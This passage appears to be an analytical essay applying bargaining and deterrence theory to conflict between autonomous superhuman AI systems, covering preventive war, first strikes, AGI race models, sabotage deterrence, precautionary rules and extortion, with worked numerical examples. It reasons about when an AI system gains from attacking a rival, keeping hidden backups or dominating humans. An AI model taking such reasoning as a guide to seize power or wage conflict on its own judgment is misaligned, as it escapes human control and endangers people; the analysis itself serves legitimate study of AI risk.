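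The problem of shifting power applies fully to AI systems. Goldstein points to steady gains from more data and computing power, sudden new abilities, and AI systems that improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous. In the earlier example, a rise from a 50 to a 90 per cent chance of victory within a year gave the other side a reason to attack at once. If the same rise took ten years, at 4 points a year, the other side would lose only about 4 by waiting another year, compared with 20 by fighting, so it could keep settling on slightly worse terms. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. But two AI systems might be in dispute over the right to self-improve, and any compromise on that would also change the balance of power between them.

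Goldstein's third concern is that a war would have no natural limits. He illustrates it with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too. Human armies have coordinated on conspicuous lines, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Those lines work best when both sides have something to lose by crossing them, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for their sparing ours.

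Two AI systems would find such lines more easily, since both would have data centres, chip factories and backups. They might agree, for example, not to attack each other's backups, much as states have agreed not to target civilians. Such a bargain would not protect human bystanders. For that, Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for nuclear war, which was to publish a price list in advance. Each human city would be matched with a cluster of AI computers, and whoever destroyed the city would forfeit the cluster. This would require somebody who cared about the cities and was strong enough to enforce the penalty.

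## Does the prospect of a permanent victory favour peace or a first strike?

Szilard's price list could work only between sides that expect to face each other again. If one side can win permanently, nobody will be left to enforce the prices. The prospect of permanent victory therefore removes one of the usual restraints on war. The risk of permanent destruction adds a different restraint, and a simple model shows how strong each effect can be.

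### When winning ends the rivalry

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that two sides can fight if doing better today means doing better tomorrow, even without the misperception, missing information or irrationality that people usually blame for wars. A settlement divides today's prize but gives up the chance of a lasting advantage. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) worked out the case where the rivalry has no fixed end.

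In a simplified version, two equal AI systems split the output of the data centres, worth 1 a year. Peace costs each of them 0.05 a year in arms, which leaves each with 0.45. A war would destroy 60 per cent of one year's output, and the winner would then hold everything for ever without needing arms. The choice depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is how much a unit of output next year is worth compared with one today. Over all future years, the two options are worth:

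- peace: 0.45/(1 − *δ*)
- war: 0.5 × (0.4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*))

At *δ* = 0.5, peace is worth 0.9 and war 0.7. At *δ* = 0.95, peace is worth 9 and war 9.7. War becomes the better choice once *δ* passes about 0.83, or 0.86 if both sides also have to pay for arms in the year of the war. An AI system that doesn't age and cares about the distant future would have a *δ* well above both figures.

If the war does permanent damage, so that 60 per cent of the output is missing every year, war is worth an average of 0.2 a year to each side, against 0.45 for peace. Peace is then better at any discount factor. Each side gets half the output on average whether they split it or fight for it, so the only gain from a victory is the end of arms spending, which totals 0.1 a year for the two sides. Peace is therefore better whenever war would permanently destroy more than a tenth of the output.

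The choice between war and peace therefore depends heavily on how much an armed peace costs. If each side spent a fifth of its income on weapons, war would be the better choice from *δ* = 0.67 upwards, and peace would always be better only if war permanently destroyed more than a fifth of the output. When war is the better choice in this model, side payments don't help, because the two sides together expect more from fighting than from peace. The bargaining range is empty even though both sides have full information and neither is growing faster than the other.

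An enforceable agreement to disarm would restore the bargaining range, but McBride and Skaperdas assume that the two sides can't make one. Clifton's value handshake or MacAskill's treaty-enforcing AI would let them make one. The result also assumes that neither side is averse to risk. If each values a share of the output at its square root, peace is worth 0.67 a year and even a war that destroyed nothing would be worth only 0.5, so neither would fight, however patient it was.

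McBride and Skaperdas think the model helps to explain why the First World War went on after everyone could see from the stalemate in the trenches that there would be no quick victory. Much of the original uncertainty had gone by then and the losses were horrendous, but each side could still hope to dominate Europe for a long time afterwards. Leaders who feared punishment at home for a bad peace would also have kept fighting, so this case can't confirm the model. Civil wars may be better evidence, because those since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough that each side should know roughly how strong the other is.

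### When one side is about to be overtaken

A preventive war is one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. In the earlier example, a side might attack because its rival is about to finish a new generation of chips. The temptation is much greater if the rival's lead would be permanent.

Suppose a war this year would have even odds, but from next year the rival would be certain to win. Each side loses 0.2 by fighting. The rival can offer at most all of this year's output, worth 1, because after that it will have no reason to give anything. Fighting now is worth 0.5/(1 − *δ*) − 0.2, which is more than 1 whenever *δ* is above 0.58. At *δ* = 0.9 it is worth 4.8.

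Powell's 2006 article treats such shifts in power as central to the commitment problem. According to McBride and Skaperdas, it also argues that private information can't explain how the Second World War started.

Permanent destruction is a poor deterrent for a side that is falling behind, because it is about to lose everything and has little left to protect. At *δ* = 0.9, war would have to permanently destroy more than three quarters of the output before that side preferred to submit, compared with a tenth when the two sides stay equal. An outcome worse than losing everything could still deter it, as in the game of Chicken, where war was worse than giving up the whole prize.

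Bismarck said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death", and his objection has force because the feared decline may never come. But when victory would be permanent, a small chance of decline may be enough to make attacking worthwhile. Suppose that if the rival fails to pull ahead, the two sides go on sharing the output equally and, for simplicity, spend nothing on arms. At *δ* = 0.9, the side that fears being overtaken would do better to attack if it put the chance of that above about 16 per cent, even if the rival offered it all of this year's output to wait.

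### How people behave in these games

McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of their game in pairs for money. The prize was 100 points a round, and arms cost each player 30. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points a round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random and took 30 points out of that round's prize. In any later rounds, the winner received all 100 points and the loser nothing. The instructions used neutral words for the two choices, "split" and "flip".

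The experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue after each round, which serves as the discount factor. In theory, players should fight if that chance is above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
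| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The longer future clearly led to more fighting. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the economist Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, because each can punish the other later. In this experiment, the loser of a fight can't punish anyone. The size of the gain had less effect than one would expect. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent increased the benefit of fighting from 15 points to 75 but hardly changed what players did. Some of them may have disliked the gamble. The odds of winning were the same whoever started the fight, so the experiment measures the attraction of a lasting win but not the fear of being hit first.

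Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested preventive war with a bargaining game. One player proposed how to divide a prize, and the other could accept or force a lottery that cost each of them a fifth of one round's prize and gave the winner everything in later rounds. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30 per cent in the first round to 70 per cent afterwards. Thirty-six people played a shorter game, with a 30 per cent chance of another round, and another 36 played a longer one, with a 70 per cent chance. In theory, the proposer in the shorter game should offer 73 per cent of the prize in the first round and the responder should accept, but in the longer game no first-round offer is large enough to keep the responder from forcing the lottery.

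Inexperienced responders rejected about as many first offers in one version as in the other. After more practice, they rejected 63 per cent in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (*p* = 0.08). Many of the rejections in the shorter game made sense, because proposers offered only 63 per cent on average. Among offers of 70 per cent or more, which give a fairer comparison, experienced players rejected 61 per cent in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one.

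With practice, players came closer to what the theory predicts, which in the longer game meant fighting more often. Tingley also had students play the longer game either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, although the margin of error included zero. If better reasoning has this effect, superhuman AI systems might fight more often than students do when the incentives favour fighting.

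*The Costs of Conflict* (2014), by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to permanent destruction. In each round, 108 students at George Mason University bought weapons and then decided whether to share a prize of 100 or fight for it. There was a 75 per cent chance of another round, and whatever a fight destroyed was gone in every later round. In one version a fight always destroyed 10, and players chose to fight 72 per cent of the time. In another it destroyed 10 for each weapon the two players had bought, and they chose to fight 38 per cent of the time. Players in the second version bought about three weapons each, so a typical fight would have destroyed around 60 of the 100 for good. Tripling the price of weapons in that version, which made an armed peace more expensive, raised the rate of fighting to 55 per cent.

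These results match the model's two main predictions, that more lasting damage discourages fighting and a more expensive peace encourages it. But victory was permanent in all the experiments, and players could lose only small sums, so the results can't show how anybody would behave if the damage included human extinction.

### When the catastrophe would hit both sides anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two rivals racing to deploy AGI may not hold back from actions that could ruin them both. The catastrophe in Tan's model is misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), not war.

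Two players race, and deploying first costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI works as intended and is worth *V* to whoever deployed it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the player who comes second gets nothing from success, the expected results are:

- first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and an even chance of success, each player deploys once the prize is worth more than 2, but loses on average unless the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

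A player who thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry, and both players can think this at once. If *D* is 100 and a player believes its own AI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, finishing first is worth 5 to that player even if the prize has no value.

Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits keeps the status quo. Striking then has to be better than the status quo, so the prize must exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is now the cost of striking, *D* the damage from retaliation and *π* the chance of disarming the rival. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, this threshold is about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working and 910 if it has a 10 per cent chance. For Fearon's 1,000-step plan, which would work 37 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 170.

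The two cases differ in what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then certainly deploy, reasoning that the race is already under way. A small change to that assumption greatly changes the prize that would tempt a player to go first. The table gives this prize for *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, including a case where waiting has a 10 per cent chance of leading the rival to hold back too.

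| Chance of success (*π*) | Rival certain to go ahead | 10% chance that it holds back | Rival certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 910 |

If there is any chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the catastrophe, *D*, matters again. With a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of restraint, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to tempt a player from 12 to 102. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, considers players who haven't yet started racing and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The two studies differ mainly in what they assume each player expects the other to do.

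Tan's result usually doesn't apply to war, because a side that decides not to start one can expect peace to last at least a little longer. The damage therefore doesn't cancel, and the nuclear threshold is the right one. Tan's result applies if each side is sure that the other is about to attack. Each then expects war whatever it does, so the damage cancels, leaving only the advantage of striking first. Jervis allowed that leaders might reason like this late in a crisis.

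Tan's model assumes that second place is worth nothing, which holds for a war between AI systems if the victory is permanent and the winner shares nothing. It also assumes that the player who comes second cannot respond, which would be false of an AI system with hidden backups and weapons. The model understates the advantage of striking first in a war, because it gives both players the same damage, whereas a successful first strike shifts most of the damage on to the victim.

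A permanent victory can also make the prize very large. Output of 1 a year for ever is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The larger prize justifies a strike with only a 10 per cent chance of success if the damage from retaliation after a failed strike stays at 100. But if the damage is permanent, it grows with patience in the same way. When a failed strike would lose as much as victory would gain, striking first is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to work. A very patient system therefore has the strongest reason to strike first when its rival can do it only temporary harm.

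### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the rival's project, with cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

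The comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas this policy threatens an attack on a research project. It therefore uses the motive for preventive war as a deterrent. Its appeal is that sabotage could stop a rival from pulling ahead with far less harm than a war, since the side that is falling behind only has to slow its rival down.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable, because the prize is so large. Suppose a racing state would gain 100 from dominance and lose 10 if its project were sabotaged. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage would work more than 91 per cent of the time. A state with secret or widely scattered data centres might well expect sabotage to succeed less often than that.

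Critics of the plan include David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in reply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite these critics in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and give their own reasons for doubting that states would fight a preventive war over AI. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, since both have nuclear weapons.

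But Rendall and colleagues also think that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems are evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They also expect an AI race to make war more likely over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

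If they are right, few people would believe early in a race that a state would attack a nuclear power's data centres to sabotage its AI. By the time the danger was obvious enough to make the threat believable, the leader might be only weeks from winning, and the state that had made the threat would have to choose quickly between a serious attack and permanent defeat. Better monitoring wouldn't necessarily help. Tan expects it to calm the early part of a race, when states can see that nobody is close to winning, but to set off a dash at the end, when the losing state can see that it is about to lose.

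Their doubts also apply less to AI systems that act for themselves. The most reassuring of the three reasons for doubt is that leaders don't take the danger seriously. That would not restrain such a system, which wouldn't dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and might see an intelligence explosion coming well before any government did.

Rendall and colleagues would rather prevent the race. They argue that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. They also want countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Such accommodation would lower the chance of a catastrophe, but it would not reduce what the winner of a race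 would gain.

### Making victory worth less

If the prize causes the danger, one remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of it. Tan suggests something like a windfall clause, an agreement that whoever profits enormously from AI will give away part of the profits. In Tan's model, a player who is guaranteed a share *S* when its rival wins will go first only if the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). Anything much less than an equal share leaves most of the problem in place. With even odds of success and *I* = 1, guaranteeing the loser a quarter raises this threshold only from 2 to 4. If *D* = 100, the loser's share must be at least about 49.5 per cent for players to wait until deployment is worth the risk to both of them together.

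A guarantee also has to go to the right party. Between two equal sides, promising a share to whoever loses a war does nothing to prevent the war, because each side is as likely to give up the share as to receive it. Reducing arms spending in peacetime works better in that case. If an arms agreement cut each side's spending from 0.05 to 0.01 a year in the first example, war would be worthwhile only above a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.83.

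Guaranteed shares are more useful when one side is about to pull ahead. In the preventive war example, with *δ* = 0.9, the side falling behind would accept all of this year's output and a guaranteed 42 per cent of every later year's instead of attacking. The rising side would keep the other 58 per cent of later output, worth 5.2 to it today, compared with 4.8 from a war. Both would gain, but the rising side would have to make the concession.

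It would also have to make the concession binding before it became dominant. No court could enforce a windfall clause against a state or an AI system that had defeated all its rivals, as it could against a company. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a player would forfeit for deploying AI without a safety certificate, but a dominant winner could take the deposit back. The loser's share would be safer if the two sides built the new system together and each kept control of part of the hardware, or if they had already handed enforcement to an AI system that neither could overrule.

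## Does a permanent loss override the ordinary weighing of risks?

Guaranteed shares and jointly held hardware would make losing less terrible, but an accident could still start a war, so some chance of a permanent loss would remain. One response is to treat such a loss as a very large harm, multiply it by its probability and compare the result with everything else at stake. A stricter response is to refuse to accept any chance of it for the sake of lesser goods. The stricter view seems to support accommodation on almost any terms, because it treats avoiding the loss as more important than anything conceded.

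Philosophers debated both views in the 1980s, when nuclear deterrence posed a similar choice. The United States could keep its arsenal and risk nuclear war, or give it up and risk Soviet domination.

### Is extinction infinitely bad?

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked readers to compare two disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive and perhaps repopulate the Earth. In the second, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so humanity ends without anyone dying early. Schell called the end of humanity the "second death", a loss separate from the deaths of people now alive, because it prevents all future generations from existing.

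He accepted that extinction might be unlikely even in a full-scale nuclear war. But he thought this made no moral difference, because the stake is in effect infinite and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people should act as if they knew that nuclear war would end the species.

The sterility example is persuasive, but the claim that extinction is infinitely bad isn't. If it were infinitely bad, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be as bad as a 99 per cent chance, and cutting the risk from 99 per cent to 1 per cent would achieve nothing. Disarmament doesn't avoid the problem, since Schell himself points out that countries could rebuild their arsenals, perhaps within months. Every policy would then carry some chance of an infinite loss, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

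In *A small chance of disaster*, John Broome (2013) holds that there must be a finite limit to how bad anything can be for a finite species on a finite planet. Settling space would raise the limit but not remove it, because only part of the universe is within reach. A finite loss can still outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and the expected loss is far larger if future generations count too. For Broome, whether a small chance of disaster should dominate a decision depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

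Schell's own remedy was to abolish sovereign states and set up a world government, as the sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) noted in a review. That would end wars between states, but it would also create the kind of unrivalled power that Finnveden and colleagues think could last for millions of years.

### Comparing the casualties

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, summarises his utilitarian case for unilateral disarmament from three years earlier. A utilitarian judges policies only by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and Lackey mainly counted lives. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence is therefore better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence, and Lackey did not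 believe that it would be.

But the ratio could easily be more than fifteen. An attacker has much less to fear from a country that can't retaliate, and the only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were on a country without nuclear weapons. In the earlier Chicken model, making war fifteen times as bad, by raising *C* from 10 to 150, makes deliberate clashes about 205 times rarer. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of accidental war in both cases, however, war becomes only about three times rarer. A defender of deterrence therefore also has to show that accidents are very rare. Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of nuclear accidents tend to assume that safeguards and calm judgment will prevent disaster, when the good outcomes so far may have been luck.

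Counting casualties also leaves out nuclear blackmail, which could let one country dominate another without attacking it. Lackey acknowledges that many people worry about this, and he discusses it elsewhere.

Lackey's 1985 article adds an argument about fairness. The five nuclear powers he counted had a third of the world's population, so deterrence put the other two thirds at risk without letting them impose a similar risk in return. He compares this with the risk from American drivers, who kill 20,000 people a year. A nuclear winter that killed 200 million people outside the United States would match 10,000 years of those deaths, and Lackey doubts that anyone can honestly expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe. Humans living alongside two rival AI systems would have the same complaint, since they could die in a war over data centres that neither system planned to share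 with them.

### The chance of avoiding both disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended deterrence, also on the basis of its consequences. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he assumes that when the stakes are extremely high, consequences override other moral considerations, at least if the aim is to prevent a disaster that involves serious injustice. This is nearly the reverse of Schell's view, because it implies that weighing consequences matters most when the stakes are extreme.

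Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, quoted in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986), is for people who can rank the relevant probabilities and losses but can't reliably put numbers on them. Under this principle, they should choose the option least likely to end in any disaster, even if the disaster it risks is the worse one. Kavka thought this option was deterrence, because he judged nuclear war under deterrence to be less likely than Soviet domination after unilateral disarmament.

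McMahan replies that this comparison leaves out two of the four relevant probabilities, that deterrence fails to prevent domination and that war breaks out even after disarmament. Suppose deterrence carries a 4 per cent chance of war and a 3 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent chance of domination. War under deterrence is then less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but disarmament still has the lower total risk of disaster, 6 per cent rather than 7. Someone who can only rank the probabilities can't add them, so they may not know which policy the principle favours.

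The principle also takes no account of how bad each disaster is. Few people would accept an 8 per cent chance of human extinction to avoid a 9 per cent chance of ten years of foreign rule, so the principle is plausible only when the two disasters are about equally bad.

McMahan's own argument comes close to the case for accommodation. He holds that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, chiefly because it could prevent future generations from existing. He concludes that a policy that makes war less likely is better even if it makes domination more likely, as long as the increase in the risk of domination isn't significantly larger than the reduction in the risk of war and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. He proposed that the United States give up nuclear weapons but keep strong conventional forces, which would remove the Soviet Union's main target for a first strike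 while preserving a way for the United States to defend itself.

He admits that the argument may fail if nuclear war is very unlikely under deterrence, because there would then be little risk to remove. He also expected the Soviet Union to have insurmountable trouble controlling a large and hostile American population. An AI system with enough loyal machines to watch everyone would not have that trouble, so this part of his case doesn't apply to such a system.

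### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Deterrence raises a further moral problem because it can depend on a willingness to retaliate when retaliation would do no good. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate in kind. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. Philosophers from Aquinas to Kant seem to have accepted that it is wrong to intend what one knows would be wrong to do. Kavka makes an exception here because the intention will very probably prevent the attack, so nobody will have to act on it. But he argues that a rational and good leader could not form such an intention, knowing that there would be conclusive reasons against acting on it.

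Developers who would never retaliate themselves could still make a credible threat by building an AI system that retaliates automatically, like a "dead hand", but a false alarm could then cause the permanent loss. Kavka's defence assumes that the threat is very likely to work, so it is weakest when most of the risk comes from accidents, which threats don't prevent.

### Weighing war against subjugation

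If rough figures are available, a system can compare expected losses instead of just counting disasters. Let *p* be the chance of war and *s* the chance of permanent subjugation without war, with a subscript D under deterrence and A under accommodation. *L* is the loss from war, *S* is the loss from subjugation, and *A* on its own is the sure cost of the concession. The expected loss is *p*<sub>D</sub>*L* + *s*<sub>D</sub>*S* under deterrence and *A* + *p*<sub>A</sub>*L* + *s*<sub>A</sub>*S* under accommodation. Accommodation is therefore better if

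(*p*<sub>D</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*L* > *A* + (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>D</sub>)*S*.

Suppose accommodation cuts the chance of war from 2 to 1 per cent but raises the chance of subjugation from 1 to 4 per cent. If *L* is 1,000 and *S* is 500, the lower risk of war reduces the expected loss by 10 and the higher risk of subjugation increases it by 15, so accommodation is worse even if the concession itself involves no loss. If *S* is only 200 and the concession involves a loss of 2, accommodation is better, because it adds 8 to the expected loss and removes 10.

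| Loss from war (*L*) | Loss from subjugation (*S*) | Sure cost (*A*) | Gain from less risk of war | Total cost of accommodation | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 10 | 15 | Deterrence |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 10 | 8 | Accommodation |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 10 | 11 | Deterrence |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 150 | Deterrence |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 65 | Accommodation |

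Making war and subjugation both ten times as bad changes the better choice only where the certain loss from the concession had decided it. Once the stakes are so large that this certain loss hardly matters, accommodation is better only if war is more than three times as bad as subjugation, because accommodation adds three percentage points of subjugation risk for each point of war risk it removes. Astronomical stakes therefore give a system a reason to ignore the certain loss from a concession, but not to prefer one permanent loss to another.

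McMahan could treat war as far worse than subjugation partly because Soviet rule would leave future generations alive and might one day end. If AI made subjugation permanent, the two losses would be closer in size. If they were equal and conceding caused no other loss, the formula would give the same answer as Kavka's principle. With the probabilities above, both would favour deterrence, because its total risk is 3 per cent rather than 5.

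The formula also supports McMahan's admission about unlikely wars. If the chance of war under deterrence is 0.1 per cent and *L* is 1,000, removing the whole risk is worth 1, so a concession that gives up 2 can't be worthwhile unless it also makes subjugation less likely. *L* has to be an average over all the ways a war might end, so a system with a good chance of winning permanently would assign it a lower value and might even expect to gain from war.

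### Whose losses count?

McMahan thought that Soviet domination of the world might leave many people no worse off than they already were, whereas a nuclear war could kill them. Humans caught between two AI systems might be in the same position. If both systems would treat humans equally well, *S* is close to zero for humans, and they should welcome almost any concession that makes war less likely. For the system making the concession, *S* could include nearly everything it wants. But if only one system cares about humans, the subjugation of that system could be as bad for humans as a war.

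The late political scientist Nathan Sears argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that governments, which usually put national security first, should put the survival of humanity first. He warned that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. His related article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* bases this argument on "survival interdependence". Gunitsky, who served on Sears's dissertation committee, explains the term as each state's survival depending more and more on what other states do. For example, a government that puts its weapons on high alert against a rival also endangers its own citizens. AI systems built to consider only one country's national interest would leave most of the loss from war out of their calculations.

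*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and suggests that lasting safety probably requires abolishing them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with opening up the subject but worry about who would speak for humanity. Appeals to survival can justify emergency powers, and a dominant state could present its own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads towards global surveillance. If they are right, an effort made in humanity's name to reduce the risk of war could raise the risk of permanent subjugation.

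### Keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), studied decisions such as whether to build on land that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, a small expected profit isn't enough reason to build now, because once they build, they can't use what they learn to decide whether to preserve the land. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

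Suppose an AI system is considering an irreversible attack on a rival. The rival is equally likely to be aggressive or to want only security, and the system will find out which next year. Compared with holding its position, attacking now gains 30 if the rival is aggressive and loses 20 if it is not, for an average gain of 5. If the system instead waits and attacks only an aggressive rival, its average gain is 0.5 × 30 = 15. It should therefore wait unless waiting would reduce that average gain by more than 10.

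The same reasoning counts against permanent concessions. Suppose a permanent handover of data centres gains 30 if the rival wants only security, because the dispute ends, and loses 20 if the rival is aggressive and uses the data centres to demand more. The average is again 5, and waiting is again worth 15. The value of keeping options open therefore favours concessions that the system can withdraw, such as payments or a one-year freeze on new weapons, provided it stays strong enough to withdraw them. But a temporary concession may not satisfy a rival that fears what will happen when it ends.

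Waiting has no such value if the system will learn nothing new, and it can put the system at a serious disadvantage if its rival is about to pull ahead. Waiting may also prevent a deal, since some agreements suit both sides only while neither knows which will be stronger.

A war that wipes out humanity leaves people no options, but subjugation leaves some as long as it might end. This difference can change the formula's answer. If permanent subjugation counts as a loss of 500, but the victims have a 60 per cent chance of eventually recovering everything they lost, the expected loss is 200. That lowers *S* from the value at which accommodation was the worse choice to the value at which it was the better one. The chance of recovery depends on how durable lock-in turns out to be.

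### A rule against any chance of permanent loss

The strictest rule would forbid any choice that carries a chance of permanent loss. In the example above, both deterrence and accommodation could end in war or subjugation, so the rule forbids both. Refusing to choose doesn't help, because doing nothing is also a policy towards the rival. The rule gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of permanent loss, which would probably be the case in a serious dispute between superhuman AI systems.

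A more workable version is to minimise the chance of permanent loss first and use everything else only to break ties. This priority is called "lexical" because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have defended a rule of this kind as a reading of the precautionary principle, which calls for precautions against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. Stefánsson criticises the rule in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*.

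This version's recommendation depends on which losses it covers. If it covers both war and subjugation, it favours deterrence, which carries a 3 per cent chance of permanent loss against 5 per cent for accommodation, no matter how much worse war would be than subjugation. If it covers only war, it favours accommodation, and would do so even if accommodation made subjugation certain and reduced the chance of war by only one in a billion. If it covers any resources that a system gives up for good, a permanent concession is itself a certain permanent loss.

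Stefánsson grants that human extinction may differ in kind from lesser disasters, but objects that under this rule the tiniest difference in the probability of extinction outweighs everything else. Before the Large Hadron Collider's first test run in 2008, critics including the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly mistaken, but Stefánsson thinks nobody could justifiably be completely certain of that. The rule would therefore have required CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, to abandon the experiment however useful it was.

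Ignoring risks below some threshold avoids that result, but then a tiny increase in risk that crosses the threshold overrides every other consideration. If the threshold is instead vague, so that no tiny increase matters by itself, a decision-maker could accept a series of slightly riskier and slightly more profitable options and end with one so dangerous that the rule would require returning to the first option. Stefánsson argues that the rule must either permit such cycles or sometimes forbid every option.

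Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, adds that a decision-maker who ignores risks below a threshold can't safely judge policies one at a time. An AI system that ignored any chance of irreversible war below 1 in 1,000 could go through a thousand disputes, each with a risk just under that level, and face a total risk of about 63 per cent.

Lexical priority is easier to defend as a rule of thumb. Its supporters say that probabilities are sometimes too uncertain for an ordinary calculation, and that a simple rule may then work better. Gunitsky makes a similar point about published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, which he says express people's confidence and not known odds like those of a lottery. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation when the two sides are close. But a rule of thumb can have exceptions, and an AI system would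 need some. If a rival knew that the system would concede anything to avoid a small chance of permanent loss, the rival could demand everything.

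## Can an AI system that shuns irreversible conflict be extorted?

Suppose everyone knows that an AI system will concede whenever refusing might start a war that nobody could undo. A rival that had never thought of attacking now has a reason to threaten the system, because the threat takes almost no effort to make and always works. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on s-risks.org, points out that giving in to one extortionist encourages others to try, whereas an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you.

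The rival can spread its demands out. If each one takes 5 per cent of what the system has left, no single demand is worth a war, but fourteen of them take more than half of what it started with. At some point the system loses the ability to fight back and has to accept whatever the rival demands.

The objection applies only to threats that the rival would otherwise have no reason to carry out. A side that is about to be overtaken may attack because that is its best option, regardless of the other side's reputation for yielding. Offering it a share of the future doesn't reward extortion. However, an extortionist has a strong incentive to pretend to be in this position.

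### Refusing some of the time

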